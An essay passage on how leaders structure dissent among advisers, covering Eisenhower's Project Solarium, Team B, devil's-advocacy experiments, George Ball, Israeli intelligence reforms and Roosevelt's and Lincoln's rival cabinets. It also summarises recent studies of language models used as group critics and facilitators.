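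### From 16 July to NSC 162/2

Eisenhower gave a whole day to the presentations. According to Cutler's *Memorandum for the Record by the Special Assistant to the President*, he wanted two hours for each team and all questions held until the end, so that questions to the first team would not take time from the others. He also suggested that the teams review their presentations together beforehand to remove duplication. The audience on 16 July included the cabinet members on the NSC, the service chiefs and the director of central intelligence.

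Cutler's notes on the discussion that followed are attached to *Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1953). Eisenhower praised the teams and said their similarities mattered more than their differences. He thought the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one, and he asked what the United States would do with Russia if it won. He also said that a government that asked free people, over a long period, for more than they wanted to give would need more and more controls and end up with a garrison state.

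Eisenhower then asked the teams to meet, agree on the best features of the three plans and combine them into one policy. After he left, they refused. Teams A and C disagreed about what the Russians intended, and six weeks together had convinced them they could not settle it. They told Cutler that their differences "could be compromised into a watered-down position but not really agreed to". Cutler reported this to Eisenhower, who "seemed very put out" and left Cutler to work out what to do next.

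Cutler had the NSC staff summarise the three plans and asked members of each team to check the summaries before the Council discussed them on 30 July. A staff paper of the same date combined the plans, which the teams had refused to do. According to Hudson, the historian William Pickett, who obtained the secret reports in 1985, traced the paper's five recommendations to the teams. Three came from Kennan's team, including strong retaliatory forces and independent allies built around Germany and Japan. One came from McCormack's team, a public statement of the areas where a Soviet advance would mean general war. The fifth, from Conolly's team, was limited aggressive action against Soviet-dominated areas "within the free world", so rollback no longer extended to Eastern Europe.

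The Council spent the autumn on a question that no team had been told to argue, which was how to weigh the cost of security against the health of the economy. On 7 October it considered a draft policy with two rival passages on the nature of the threat. One side wanted to meet the necessary costs of security first. The other regarded damage to the American economy as a second threat, to be balanced against the Soviet one. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, asked who was on which side. Eisenhower replied that he would rather not know, because the Council would work better if nobody's identity was an issue. Dulles complained that they had no estimate of what the defence system would cost, so a decision to cut taxes would be "reached in the dark".

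The *Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, also records an objection from the attorney general, Herbert Brownell. He said the Council was doing the president a disservice by reconciling the two sides, because the president should have both statements in front of him when he decided on actual programmes. Cutler answered that the departments needed one agreed text as a guide. Both were right, because a disagreement that helps a president choose is of little use to officials who have to carry out the decision, and the Council was trying to serve both the president and the officials with one document. The Council adopted wording that Eisenhower suggested.

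The result was NSC 162/2, which the National Security Council (1953) adopted at the end of October. The paper gave priority to the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage", and its opening lines listed protecting the economy alongside defence. It accepted that Soviet leaders might in time become willing to negotiate. It also concluded that the West could detach a major satellite from the Soviet bloc only by war or with Soviet consent, which ruled out most of what Conolly's team had proposed. Some officials found the paper vague. Foreign Relations of the United States records that when the redraft came to the Council, Cutler insisted it gave adequate guidance despite a feeling that it lacked sharpness and new content.

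### Was Eisenhower choosing?

Historians disagree about what Eisenhower wanted from the exercise. John Lewis Gaddis, writing in 1982 before the reports were public, saw it as a search for the best of the available options. Richard Immerman argued in 1990 that Eisenhower had "stacked the deck" to unite a divided administration behind a policy he already favoured.

Hudson sets out Immerman's case and notes that the evidence for it is circumstantial. Eisenhower wanted Kennan, not Paul Nitze, to defend containment. Nitze was the main author of Truman's later, more military version of the policy. The staffing plan of 18 May lists him as an ordinary member of Kennan's team, but he was not on it on 16 July. A possible fourth team, which would have argued for preventive war, was dropped early on. Andrew Goodpaster, a member of Conolly's team who became one of Eisenhower's closest aides, said in 1982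 that Eisenhower had put him on the team to moderate it. Robert Bowie, then head of policy planning at the State Department, recalled that Eisenhower wanted his officials to hear the arguments and then hear him announce the decision.

These are recollections from about thirty years later, by men who admired Eisenhower. If Eisenhower did choose Goodpaster to moderate the rollback plan, it had little effect, because the plan still included atomic weapons in Korea and an attack on Hainan. The policy Eisenhower got was only partly Kennan's. Kennan's proposals on Germany attracted little attention, and the emphasis on nuclear retaliation owed at least as much to McCormack's team. Eisenhower seems to have started with a firm view about time and cost and left much else open.

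Eisenhower does well on the test of genuine choice under either reading. Given the same three reports, Dulles would very probably have chosen some mixture of the line and rollback, so the decision depended on who was president. If Immerman is right, the two men already differed on 8 May and the presentations did little to change that. Eisenhower could also give the right kind of reasons for rejecting the main rival plan, as his remarks about occupying Russia and the garrison state show. It is less clear that he had real alternatives. Rollback was a serious option with a budget and a timetable, but he never heard a developed case for cheaper defence, although he leaned towards it himself.

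In Immerman's reading, the advisers ratified the president's choice. Goodpaster thought that Solarium gave the administration a "single controlling idea", after which Eisenhower no longer had to influence every decision. This partly answers Destler's worry about advisers who lose an argument and then return to run their departments. Officials who have heard their favoured policy argued in full, and heard the president reject it for stated reasons, have less excuse for pursuing it anyway.

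A leader who arranges a debate to reach a conclusion he already holds keeps his control but gives up most of his chance of being corrected. If his staff had arranged the same presentations to reach that conclusion without telling him, he would only have been ratifying their decision.

### Team B

Twenty-three years after Project Solarium, the United States tried a different kind of competition. Conservative critics, including members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, believed that the CIA was underestimating Soviet strength. In 1975 the board proposed that outsiders produce a rival estimate from the same secret evidence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

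Two of the three outside panels studied technical questions about air defence and missile accuracy. The third, on Soviet strategic objectives, became famous as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, whom the Solarium planners had first listed for Kennan's team. The organisers deliberately picked people who took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did, and Team B acknowledged this in its report.

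Team B concluded that Soviet leaders did not accept a nuclear stalemate and were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the CIA of counting weapons while assuming that Soviet planners thought like American ones. When the two sides met in November 1976, the CIA sent fairly junior analysts to face a panel of professors, generals and former officials, and by most accounts the analysts did badly. This was the kind of mismatch between advocates that George wanted to avoid.

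Many of Team B's specific judgements were wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. The panel found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested this might mean the Soviets had already deployed one, which they had not. In 1983 the CIA concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed sharply from 1976, the year of the exercise. In *Killing Detente* (1998), the main history of the episode, Anne Hessing Cahn found that little in the panel's claims about weapons held up.

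Team B had a better case on military doctrine. For *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials, who confirmed that the general staff had planned seriously for fighting a nuclear war. But the interviews also suggested that Soviet leaders dreaded such a war and that American analysts had underestimated how strongly they were deterred.

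The mistake in the design was to challenge the CIA from one side only, with nobody assigned in 1976 to argue that its estimates were too high. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces, in the years when Team B's supporters were calling the estimates too low.

Suppose an agency estimates that a rival will build 100 bombers, and the true number will be 80. A team of hawks says 150. A cautious leader who can't check either figure might split the difference and plan for 125, which is further from the truth than the agency's estimate. If a second team had argued for 60, she would have had no reason to move up, and some reason to ask why two groups with the same evidence were 90 bombers apart. She also learns very little from the conclusion of a team that the organisers chose for its existing views. She can learn only from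 its arguments, which she may not be able to judge.

Solarium's teams, like Team B, had assigned conclusions, but Eisenhower heard from three of them, and Teams A and C argued for opposing strategies. A Senate committee that reviewed Team B in 1978 complained that the panel represented only one segment of opinion.

The two exercises also served different people. Pipes's team did more to limit Jimmy Carter's options than to inform Gerald Ford, who had already lost the election when it finished. The team reported to the intelligence director and the advisory board that had wanted the exercise. Its conclusions reached the newspapers in December 1976, before Carter took office, and opponents of arms control used them for years afterwards.

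### The working parts

Some features of Solarium seem to account for most of its value, although each was applied less strictly in 1953 than the project's admirers suggest.

Because the terms were set centrally, each strategy had a team, including the one Eisenhower liked least. But whoever writes the terms also sets the agenda, and here the range of debate was fixed before anyone began work. Preventive war dropped out, although McCormack's team considered it before rejecting it. The historian Melvyn Leffler, whom Hudson cites, points out that no team explored easing tensions with Moscow.

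Giving every team the same information makes their disagreements easier to interpret, because otherwise the leader can't tell whether they differ about facts or about judgement. But the intelligence the teams shared in 1953 was thin. Michael Gallagher, another scholar in Hudson's survey, found that the teams' intelligence experts had to rely on their own speculation, which helps to explain why A and C reached different conclusions about the Soviet Union.

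Separating the teams gives each one time to strengthen a weak option before critics attack it. In an ordinary committee, somebody would have pointed out in the first hour that the allies would hate rollback, and the committee would probably have dropped the idea. Conolly's team had weeks to work out an answer to that objection. The plenary sessions probably did little harm, since each team still had to deliver its own plan.

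Eisenhower then heard the teams in person, before any staff officer had merged their plans. This guards against advisers settling their differences in private, the fourth fault in George's list. Cutler's summaries came afterwards, and the teams checked them. If the merger Eisenhower wanted had come first, he would have read in a single document that the similarities outweighed the differences, and might never have learned that Teams A and C thought their disagreement was fundamental.

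### Attempts to revive it

Eisenhower's administration never made Solarium a regular procedure, and Hudson knows of no later president who has repeated it, although policy writers have called for a new one since at least 2008. The closest imitation came from Congress, which created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in its defence legislation for 2019. Three teams studied deterrence, constant engagement with adversaries, and international norms. The commission was looking for agreement, and no single leader had to choose among the teams' strategies. It blended their work into "layered deterrence" and sent Congress more than 75 recommendations.

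Smith, Clayton and Bray, who worked on the 2025 proposal at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, want to make the Solarium method a core part of national strategy in Britain. Smith is a senior civil servant, and the paper is mostly about procedure. They think several exercises might run in parallel, on matters such as migration, the social contract and the pace of the move to net zero emissions. They leave open who would sponsor an exercise when a prime minister, unlike Eisenhower on defence, has only partial control of the policy. They also leave open whether to hold it in secret. Secrecy let the 1953 teams speak freely, but it would suit a debate about pensions or immigration poorly.

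Project Solarium took little of the leader's time. Eisenhower gave it about a day at the start, a day at the end and occasional attention in between, far less than a full debate on every issue would take. But the documents don't support the claim that the exercise arguably helped prevent nuclear war. The method also suited an unusual president. After his wartime command, Eisenhower could question a general's war plan with confidence, but few prime ministers could do the same with three rival plans for the pension system.

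No government appears to have run an exercise like Solarium with AI teams. An aide could easily copy most of the arrangements by giving each system its own strategy and keeping the systems apart. The aide could also add, at little cost, the teams that Eisenhower lacked, including one to argue for spending less.

The refusal on 16 July would be harder to reproduce with AI advisers. Kennan had believed in containment for years, and neither his team nor Conolly's would pretend to agree when the president asked them to. Their refusal showed Eisenhower's staff that the conflict was real and where it lay. An AI system that has argued for rollback because a prompt told it to has no such stake in the argument. If asked to combine its plan with its rival's, it would probably write a smooth compromise immediately, which the leader could easily mistake for agreement.

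## Devil's advocates and authentic dissenters

Kennan's and Conolly's teams refused to merge their plans because they had concluded that their disagreement was real. A devil's advocate, by contrast, doesn't have to believe the criticism, and everyone in the room knows it. Devil's advocacy is the easiest of the safeguards to use, since it takes one person and perhaps half an hour of a meeting. Researchers have also run far more experiments on it than on multiple advocacy or the Solarium method, and some of those experiments suggest that an assigned critic is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees.

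### What an assigned critic is for

The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). One official argued for making a candidate a saint, and the devil's advocate argued against it, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. Most of the people deciding, including the pope, tended to start out in the candidate's favour. The Church removed the traditional role in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it did not assign an official to object but invited a willing critic, the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. It heard his argument and decided that it was irrelevant.

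The psychologist Irving Janis, who helped score the nineteen crises from Truman to Nixon, had recommended devil's advocates to governments in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). Groupthink was his term for what happens when members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves and take one another's silence for agreement. Janis advised leaders to hold back their own preferences at the start, to have separate groups work on the same question, and to bring in outside experts. He also wanted at least one member to play devil's advocate whenever a group weighed its options.

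Janis wanted leaders to assign a devil's advocate mainly because a critic in a close group risks looking disloyal. If the leader assigns the criticism, objecting becomes part of the critic's job, and colleagues have less cause to resent it. The assignment should also bring out assumptions that nobody states because everybody shares them. Janis thought the advocate should argue as cleverly as a good lawyer, since a group can easily turn the role into a ritual.

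Management researchers compare devil's advocacy with two other procedures. Suppose a transport ministry wants to build a rail tunnel because it expects freight traffic to double:

- Under the *consensus method*, the officials discuss the plan until everyone can accept some version of it.
- Under *devil's advocacy*, one official or subgroup attacks the plan. They question the traffic forecast and the budget, the planners revise their proposal, and the critics attack it again.
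- Under *dialectical inquiry*, a second subgroup reverses the plan's assumptions and builds the best plan it can on the opposite ones. If freight traffic is going to fall, perhaps the ministry should repair the existing line. The two sides then debate which assumptions to keep.

Richard Mason, the management scholar who proposed dialectical inquiry in 1969, objected that a devil's advocate only criticizes a plan without offering another. This limits how well a devil's advocate protects a leader's control. A minister who hears a good attack on the tunnel has better reasons to hesitate, but she still has only one plan to sign, whereas dialectical inquiry would give her a second plan to consider.

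### Experiments on structured conflict

In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had small groups of business students analyse a company's problems using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Judges then rated the groups' recommendations and the assumptions they had identified. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to work together again and accept the decision. George had expected a decision's quality and its acceptance to conflict in this way.

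One explanation is that open conflict makes better use of the group's members. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's performance with its members' average individual performance. Groups using either conflict method did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not.

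Charles Schwenk pooled the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. They usually compared the techniques with an "expert" approach, in which the decision-maker receives a single recommendation that nobody criticises. This is much closer to a leader's ordinary situation than a student committee is. Devil's advocacy improved on the expert approach more clearly than dialectical inquiry did. Schwenk later took a more favourable view of both techniques, writing with Valacich in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research had shown each to beat expert-based approaches.

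It is still unclear which of the two techniques works better, because results have tended to reverse when researchers changed the task. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. This time the devil's advocacy groups produced the better assumptions but took longer to write their plans.

Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computer business game instead of a written case. They used sixteen groups of students and eight groups of experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry groups spent more on factories and research. Participants preferred both conflict methods to consensus, which was the opposite of the 1986 finding. But the managers' experiment had only two groups for each method, and a larger research budget is not necessarily a better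 strategy.

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies spanning fifty years. Case and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry, while laboratory experiments favoured devil's advocacy. Fjermestad suggested that one factor might be that managers with authority took part in the field studies, whereas the experiments had no leaders. The experiments therefore give good evidence that structured conflict can help a group of equals write a better plan, but very little evidence about a person who listens to the conflict and then decides alone.

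The evidence from intelligence work is also encouraging. Coulthart, in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, drew a random sample from more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence that devil's advocacy works. But of the 80 analysts he surveyed at an American intelligence agency, a third said they never used structured techniques of this kind, although a 2004 law had required analysts to use them. Lack of time did not seem to be the reason. Analysts used the techniques more if they had trained in them and thought them valuable.

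### Acted dissent and real dissent

Most of these studies compared an assigned critic with no critic. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know how an assigned critic compares with someone who really disagrees.

In Nemeth's first experiment, four people sat at a table separated by partitions and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, in bands of $75,000. Her team knew from earlier testing that participants would favour a low award, and all of them chose less than $150,000. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but were written in advance by the experimenters. In one version, everybody agreed with the participant. In another, one person argued for a high award and appeared to believe in it. In a third, the same person made the same arguments after the experimenter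 had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced the apparently sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of the position they already held. Spirituality & Health reports that they seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right all along.

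Perhaps those participants assumed that the devil's advocate secretly agreed with them. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with a management problem and three kinds of devil's advocate. One group didn't know what the advocate really thought, another knew that the advocate agreed with the majority, and the third knew that the advocate believed the arguments. The script was the same each time. After eight rounds of discussion, participants suggested as many solutions as they could.

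The three kinds of devil's advocate did equally badly. Only the authentic dissenter led participants to think of more solutions and more creative ones. The result for the last kind of advocate is surprising because the group heard a sincere person make a sincere argument. This advocate differed from the authentic dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked for the argument.

Nemeth measured how people think rather than whether they reach the right answer. An experiment with more realistic participants had a similar result. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members already favoured the same option, and in others they disagreed. Half of the conditions also included a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports their favourite option,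 and real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Disagreement seems to have worked largely by making people less sure of their own conclusion when they found that a colleague had reached a different one.

Real disagreement helps a group even when every member is wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 three-person groups a hiring problem in which no member could identify the best of four candidates without the others' information. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the right answer. Groups whose members disagreed found it significantly more often, even if none had started with the right candidate. The disagreeing groups also discussed the candidates more intensively and were somewhat less biased in what they discussed.

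Devil's advocacy can still help when there is real disagreement. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) reports an experiment on the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. This tendency was weaker in groups that had both a genuine difference of opinion and an assigned critic. The assigned role may have made it easier to air a disagreement that already existed. That is close to what Janis had hoped for, but it depends on some member already having doubts, and in Moens's account of the Carter White House nobody did.

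### Why acting persuades less

Part of the reason is that a sincere objection is itself evidence. Suppose a governor thinks one plan in five is bad. Her finance chief objects to 80% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. Out of 100 plans, he will object to 16 of the 20 bad ones and 16 of the 80 good ones. So when he objects, the chance that the plan is bad rises from 20% to 50%, even if the governor doesn't understand his argument.

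A devil's advocate objects to all 100 plans, so his objection leaves the chance at 20%, and the governor can learn only from his arguments. A leader who can judge arguments loses little by this. Machiavelli's unwise prince can't judge them, so an assigned critic is almost worthless to him, though a sincere one still gives him a useful warning.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Nemeth's last group knew that the advocate was sincere and it made no difference. She suggests that people treat a role-player differently regardless of what they know about the role-player's beliefs. They have no reason to argue with someone who can't be persuaded to drop an assigned position. She makes this point central to her case against the technique in an interview for Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. A sincere dissenter also shows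 some courage by persisting when everyone else disagrees, while someone following instructions takes no comparable risk.

### George Ball as official critic

George Ball was under secretary of state when Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam. In October 1964 he wrote a memorandum of more than 60 pages challenging the assumptions behind American policy and sent it to Dean Rusk, Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, the three men whose advice Johnson relied on most. It did not reach Johnson until February 1965. From then on, Ball argued against escalation in person and in further papers.

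James Thomson worked on Asian policy under Kennedy and Johnson. In his 1968 *Atlantic* article *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, he wrote that George Ball's colleagues encouraged Ball to act as the resident devil's advocate and invited him to speak his piece from time to time. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, the others could feel that they had heard the other side, and the escalation went on. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. George Reedy, once Johnson's press secretary, remembered meetings in which several senior men argued at length for the war and Ball then got a few minutes to disagree. Because everyone expected him to disagree, they discounted what he said.

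Ball was an authentic dissenter whom Johnson had labeled a devil's advocate. In his memoir, *The Past Has Another Pattern* (1982), Ball wrote that Johnson chose the label so that if word of his opposition got out, it would look like a routine exercise. Ball accepted the protection but resented later writers who took the label literally. Nemeth's experiments suggest that the label alone could have weakened his effect on the others in the room, even though they knew what he believed.

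Johnson did listen to Ball. At a long meeting on 21 July 1965, Ball told him that the United States could not win, and Johnson asked whether withdrawal would make the country look like a paper tiger and break the word of three presidents. Johnson therefore heard the case for the main alternative from its strongest supporter and could say why he rejected it. On the test of genuine choice, he does better than George W. Bush did over Iraq. The way Ball was treated reduced Johnson's chance of being corrected more than it reduced his control. The other advisers could also tell themselves that they had considered withdrawal, which made it easier to stop considering it. Ball left the government in September 1966.

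### Israel's standing critics

Israel made the devil's advocate a permanent part of its military intelligence directorate after the 1973 war. Egypt and Syria attacked that October while the directorate still believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could neutralise the Israeli air force. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed the directorate's attachment to this theory, which Israelis came to call "the concept". In response, the directorate set up a small department to challenge its own estimates. The department is nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

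Yosef Kuperwasser, who had run the directorate's research division, described the department in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). The department criticised the analysts' papers, wrote papers arguing for contrary conclusions, and examined the possibility of sudden, unexpected changes for the worse. Its officers were experienced people whom the analysts respected. Their memoranda went straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so no intermediate chief could block them. On paper, this arrangement meets most of the objections to a devil's advocate without standing.

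The directorate still went into October 2023 with another mistaken theory. The Israeli military's inquiries, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a major war. They had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault and considered it unrealistic. Whatever the department's officers wrote that year did not change the directorate's view.

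Part of the difficulty may come from having a permanent critic at all. If a department sends out fifty contrary papers a year and one is right, a commander has good reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The department can keep its reputation by objecting less often, but then it no longer does its job of challenging everything.

An authentic dissenter had no more success. In November 2023 Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman of *The New York Times* reported that an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had warned in July that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the captured plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her analysis but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. She insisted it was not. She was everything Nemeth asks of a dissenter, sincere, well informed and persistent, but the colonel outranked her and her warning did not change the assessment.

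### A legal right to disagree

The US Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of service heads, the principal military adviser to the president. Until then the chiefs had advised as a body, and critics complained that the advice they agreed on was too bland to help. Giving one officer the job made the advice clearer but created a risk that the chairman would present his own opinion as the whole military's.

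Under Section 151 of Title 10 of the US Code, any other member of the Joint Chiefs may give the chairman advice that disagrees with the chairman's or adds to it. The chairman must present it to the president, the National Security Council or the defence secretary at the same time as his own. The president can also ask any member for advice directly. The chairman may not let a colleague's dissent unduly delay his own advice, so members cannot block that advice by dissenting.

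General Ridgway seems to have submitted his study of intervention in Indochina after Eisenhower had made up his mind, and Ball's memorandum took four months to get from three colleagues to Johnson. Section 151 cleverly guards against such delays by requiring disagreement to arrive with the recommendation. The chairman also has no discretion to withhold it, so this part of the process doesn't depend on a neutral custodian.

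But an officer still has to use the right, and the law cannot remove the risk of doing so. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, publicly rejected the estimate two days later. Other officers could see that they might be publicly contradicted if they spoke frankly. The right also covers only about half a dozen people with similar careers, who may well share the same assumptions.

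In December 2006, Bush met the chiefs at the Pentagon to discuss sending more troops to Iraq. Most of them told him they were against it, partly because they feared it would exhaust the army. Bush sent the troops anyway and also agreed to enlarge the army and the Marine Corps. He didn't need section 151 to hear their objections, since he had gone to ask them himself. This was a much clearer case of choice than the invasion had been, because he knew who disagreed and why, and he changed part of his plan in response.

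### Language models as dissenters

An AI critic runs no career risk and can keep objecting indefinitely, so a chatbot looks like a natural devil's advocate. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested an early version with groups that were making decisions using an AI system's recommendations. A second system, built on a large language model, argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority. Arguing against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI when they should and not otherwise, and it did not make the task feel much harder. Models have improved greatly since then, so the experiment is mainly of interest for its design.

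Other researchers have studied groups with a hierarchy, which are more like a leader's office. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people in South Korea into twelve groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The briefing steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, and the seniors could influence the junior's pay. A language model posted a polite counterargument after every eight messages. Satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, with the largest rise among the juniors. The juniors did not feel significantly safer about speaking up.

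In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added a second arrangement that also let the junior send the AI a private message. The AI rephrased the message and posted it as its own opinion among its usual counterarguments, so the seniors couldn't tell it came from a person. Only the junior knew about this channel. It was meant to make real dissent safe, but juniors felt less safe, with ratings averaging 3.17 against 4.25 with no AI. They also felt more marginalised and less influential.

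The interviews explain why. One senior said of the AI, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors had watched the seniors dismiss their sincere objections as machine output. Johnson had cast Ball as a devil's advocate, but Ball's colleagues could at least see that he meant what he said. The AI turned authentic dissenters into devil's advocates more completely, because the seniors could not see that anyone meant the objections.

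The later Korean study appears to include the earlier one's groups, because the juniors' safety scores in the counterargument groups are identical in both (mean 4.08, standard deviation 2.15). The two studies therefore count as less than two pieces of evidence. Neither had a correct answer to judge the decisions against. About 80% of the decisions in the larger study went the seniors' way, so the AI critic made the discussion more pleasant for the juniors but did little to change who decided.

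Another experiment used a task with a correct answer. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member saw four public facts about every candidate and two private ones, so the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing the private facts. Some groups worked alone. In others, a facilitator built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model, read the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. The facilitator did not know which candidate was best.

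With the facilitator, 52 of 92 groups (56.5%) chose correctly, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without it. The odds of success were about 2.7 times higher with the facilitator, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 5.64, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The facilitator worked equally well whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Participants preferred the shared version, and some disliked each person getting different messages.

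These results don't show how much the devil's advocacy contributed, because every facilitated group had access to all three kinds of help. Nearly everyone received a summary, and most people also saw a devil's advocate message. There is some reason to doubt that the gain came from provoking disagreement. Facilitated groups sent about 60% more messages agreeing on a choice and were far more likely to vote unanimously. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so some of the gain may have come from getting unanimous votes in groups that had already found the answer.

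The design does contain a useful idea for building an AI critic for a leader. The facilitator scored the conversation after new messages and intervened only when the score passed a threshold, whereas the Korean systems objected on a fixed schedule. The facilitator's objections were therefore some evidence that the group was moving fast and had not examined the alternatives.

An aide could go further and ask an AI system to object only when it judges the plan worse than an available alternative. By the governor's arithmetic, an objection would then be a warning in itself. The AI would be more like the finance chief than the devil's advocate, provided that its judgement is good and it doesn't withhold objections to please the governor. But the seniors in the Korean experiment ignored the AI because it was an AI, without asking how it had decided to object. A leader would need to see the system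 approve some of her plans before its disapproval could mean much to her.

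## Cabinets of rivals

Lyndon Johnson could listen to George Ball's objections and carry on regardless, because Ball had no following that Johnson needed. In a cabinet of rivals, the leader appoints critics who are harder to ignore. Each has a department, a party faction or a reputation that the leader did not create, and each wants to outdo the others.

Suppose a prime minister's finance and defence ministers both hope to succeed her. If the defence minister hides the true cost of a new warship, the finance minister gains by finding out and telling her. If the defence minister wants to force a decision on her, he needs allies in the cabinet, and the finance minister has little reason to help him. The prime minister learns what each would have hidden from her, and only she can settle their dispute. The arrangement fails if the two make a deal, such as a warship for one and a tax cut for the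 other, and present it to her as agreed policy.

### Roosevelt's overlapping assignments

Franklin Roosevelt set his subordinates against one another more deliberately than any other president. Hess and Pfiffner explain in *The Evolving Modern Presidency* (2020) that he did not ask his cabinet for collective advice, and that he created many new agencies that reported directly to him and encroached on the departments' responsibilities.

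Public works are the usual example of rivalry among Roosevelt's advisers. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, ran an agency that planned large, durable projects and checked every contract. Harry Hopkins, who ran emergency relief, wanted to put unemployed people to work at once. When Congress voted nearly $5 billion for relief in 1935, both men fought for control of it, and Hopkins won control of more of the money. In the process, Roosevelt heard the case against each programme from the person most eager to make it.

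In *The Coming of the New Deal* (1958), the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. defended Roosevelt's practice of giving ambitious officials overlapping duties. They could not settle matters among themselves, so the decisions, and the power to make them, stayed with Roosevelt. Richard Neustadt's *Presidential Power* (1960) describes how the competition affected the quality of Roosevelt's information. One aide recalled that Roosevelt would send him to investigate some complicated business. When the aide reported back, Roosevelt would already know what he had found, along with something he had missed. Roosevelt seldom revealed his source. After one or two such meetings, the aide became very careful about his facts.

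So the rivalry caught mistakes and also discouraged them. But the evidence comes mostly from people who admired Roosevelt, and the method had drawbacks. Good Authority's *Where's that Team of Rivals?* (2013) lists the demands on the president's time and effort, slower decisions and a backbiting staff. Roosevelt came to want more orderly help. A committee he appointed reported that "The President needs help", and in 1939 he created the Executive Office of the President, the start of the large presidential staff.

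### Lincoln's team

Abraham Lincoln gave cabinet posts to the men he had beaten for the Republican nomination in 1860. William Seward became secretary of state, Salmon Chase took the Treasury, Simon Cameron the War Department, and Edward Bates became attorney general. Doris Kearns Goodwin's *Team of Rivals* (2005) made this cabinet famous. Goodwin argued that Lincoln's confidence and emotional skill turned his competitors into an effective team.

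The cabinet crisis of December 1862 illustrates how rivals can protect a president. Chase had been telling Republican senators that Seward dominated Lincoln and that the cabinet had no real say. The senators demanded Seward's removal, and Seward offered to resign. Lincoln then invited the senators to meet with the rest of the cabinet. Chase could not repeat in front of his colleagues what he had said in private, and the next day he too offered to resign. Lincoln refused both resignations, so neither faction could claim a victory.

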